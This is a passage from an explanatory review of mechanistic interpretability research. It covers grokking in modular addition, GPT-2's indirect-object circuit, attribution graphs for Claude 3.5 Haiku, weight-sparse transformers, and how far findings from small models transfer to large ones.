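If this explanation is correct, the weights from neurons to logits should use only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The team found that the part of the weight matrix outside these directions was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, the predicted function explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A single frequency was enough to approximate 433 of the 512 neurons well.

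Ablations gave the strongest evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, but removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. If the explanation had left out something the model needed, the second ablation should have raised the loss. When the team removed only the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats from random guessing.

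Nanda and colleagues then tracked two new measures across training, the loss with only the five frequencies left in and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. The model mostly memorised for the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the addition circuit grew while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only in the last stage, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that were interfering with the circuit.

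An internal measure therefore changed well before the model's behaviour did, and safety researchers would need this kind of early signal to forecast a dangerous ability. But the team could define its measures only after studying the finished model, and could not predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues describe this limitation as typical of such measures. They also report that Vikrant Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as competition between memorising and generalising circuits, and correctly predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or lose its ability to generalise.

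The algorithm in Nanda's model does not generalize far. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites Zhong and colleagues' finding that some transformers solve the same task with a different algorithm, called "Pizza" rather than "Clock". *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the research to other mathematical operations, notes that the model's use of frequencies is specific to modular addition.

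### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood and Berkeley studied how GPT-2 Small, a model not built for interpretability, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

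The team traced the computation backwards from the logits with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sent directly to a chosen later part with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If Mary's lead shrank, that connection had carried information about the names. In this way they found 26 attention heads in seven groups. The main steps are:

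1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", with the help of previous-token heads. Both signal that a name has been repeated and where it first appeared.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pass this signal on.
3. Name-mover heads attend to names and copy them to the output. The signal steers them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

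The other two groups were less expected. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup name movers mostly take over only when the normal ones fail. When the team removed all the normal name movers, Mary's lead fell by only 5%.

These induction heads passed the usual test on repeated random tokens. In the 2021 account, an induction head at the second "John" would make "went" more likely, but in this circuit later heads use its output mainly as a pointer to the first "John". Changing the position in the signals from the induction and duplicate-token heads reduced Mary's lead at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect. The team did not find out how the induction heads produce the pointer. The description of induction heads from small models correctly predicted where these heads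 attend, but not how the rest of GPT-2 uses their output.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit against three standards:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should perform like the full model. With every other head's output replaced by an average, the circuit kept 87% of Mary's lead.
- **Completeness:** removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But a search for the worst cases found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original lead.
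- **Minimality:** every head should matter. Each changed the lead by at least 1% of its original size once the team had removed certain other heads.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so an explanation can score high on faithfulness and still be incomplete. The circuit also leaves the MLP layers unexplained, although the model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first. In an early look at the next larger GPT-2 model, the team found that some of the heads that most affected the answer did not attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

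The circuit helped the team find a weakness in GPT-2. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admitted that someone could have thought of this without knowing the circuit.

The circuit is now so well known that language models can describe it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main groups of heads, though it wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery. An AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may therefore be repeating what it learned in training.

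### Attribution graphs

To trace computations through MLP layers, researchers needed a substitute for polysemantic neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a version in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. They trained up to 30 million such features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

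For a given prompt, the team froze the attention patterns and the normalisation and added a correction for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The effect of one feature on the next is then linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its contribution to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight, added up over all the direct routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. An attribution graph shows the most important of these contributions. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters.

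This is path expansion with learned features added, so the algebra from tiny models carried over to a commercial one. But the features are only approximate. In an 18-layer research model, replacing the MLP layers with features, without corrections, left the top prediction unchanged on about half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. The corrections appear in the graphs as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. When the team gave Claude a malware request written in scrambled letters, error nodes accounted for almost everything on the scrambled words.

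Induction is a clear example of what the graphs miss. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that this could be seen as a step backwards, since the analysis of two-layer models had explained why the model attended there.

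Explaining attention this way is much harder in a large model. With about a hundred active features at each position, the score between two positions in one head has around 10,000 terms. Kamath and colleagues later calculated such terms, but according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they usually don't form a simple circuit because behaviours are spread across heads.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have replicated or extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features inside models.

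### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, released in November 2025, OpenAI researchers returned to purpose-built models. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

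One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. An early MLP layer produces two signals, one marking any opening quotation mark and one indicating whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has nine connections and follows the division described in the 2021 framework, in which the QK circuit determines where a head attends and the OV circuit determines what it copies.

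Another circuit, which the researchers understood less completely, resembles induction. It tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the `set()` that follows it. When the name appears again, a later head matches it to that copy and retrieves the type.

A third circuit led to a prediction about ordinary models. The specially trained model chooses between closing a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If the signal is 1 at two brackets and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore expected the model to omit the second bracket in long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence that findings from a specially trained model can apply to ordinary ones, although it concerns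 only one simple behaviour.

The team also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translated activations between them. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

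Sparse models can't replace ordinary models because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach similar ability. The team also struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the weights in ordinary models.

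### How far small models are a guide to large ones

The mathematics of the residual stream transfers best from small models to large ones, because it depends on the architecture and not on what a model has learned. Findings about learned components transfer less reliably. GPT-2 and Claude both have induction heads, but nobody could have worked out from a two-layer model that GPT-2 would use them as pointers. Measurements transfer even less reliably; for example, SoLU helped less in the 64-layer model than in smaller ones.

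Wang and colleagues compared their detailed study of one behaviour to biologists' use of model organisms, such as fruit flies, to learn about other species. The OpenAI team hoped to build a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, and use the patterns in them to decide what to look for in the largest models. Both arguments depend on universality, the claim from the vision research that different networks learn similar circuits. The bracket experiment supports it, but the two algorithms for modular addition show that it can fail even between small networks trained on the same task.

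A small transformer trained on the board game Othello provided a more demanding test of the idea that features are directions. Earlier researchers had found that the model tracked the board, but not as simple directions for black and white pieces, which seemed to contradict the idea. Chris Olah suggested that the model might be using different features. Nanda then found directions for "my colour" and "opponent's colour", which makes sense because the model plays both sides. Changing the activations along these directions made the model play moves that were legal on the altered board. This result supported the idea, although again in a small model.

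Even small models can be hard to understand. In an update on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Adam Jermyn, Adly Templeton and colleagues wrote that they knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks recognise handwritten digits. Modular addition has a neat mathematical solution, and the OpenAI team hand-picked the three circuits it studied because they looked simple. Success in these cases is therefore weak evidence about behaviour that may have no short description.

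The OpenAI researchers accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They suggest the narrower goal of training a sparse model, with bridges to a large one, only on texts that involve an important behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request.
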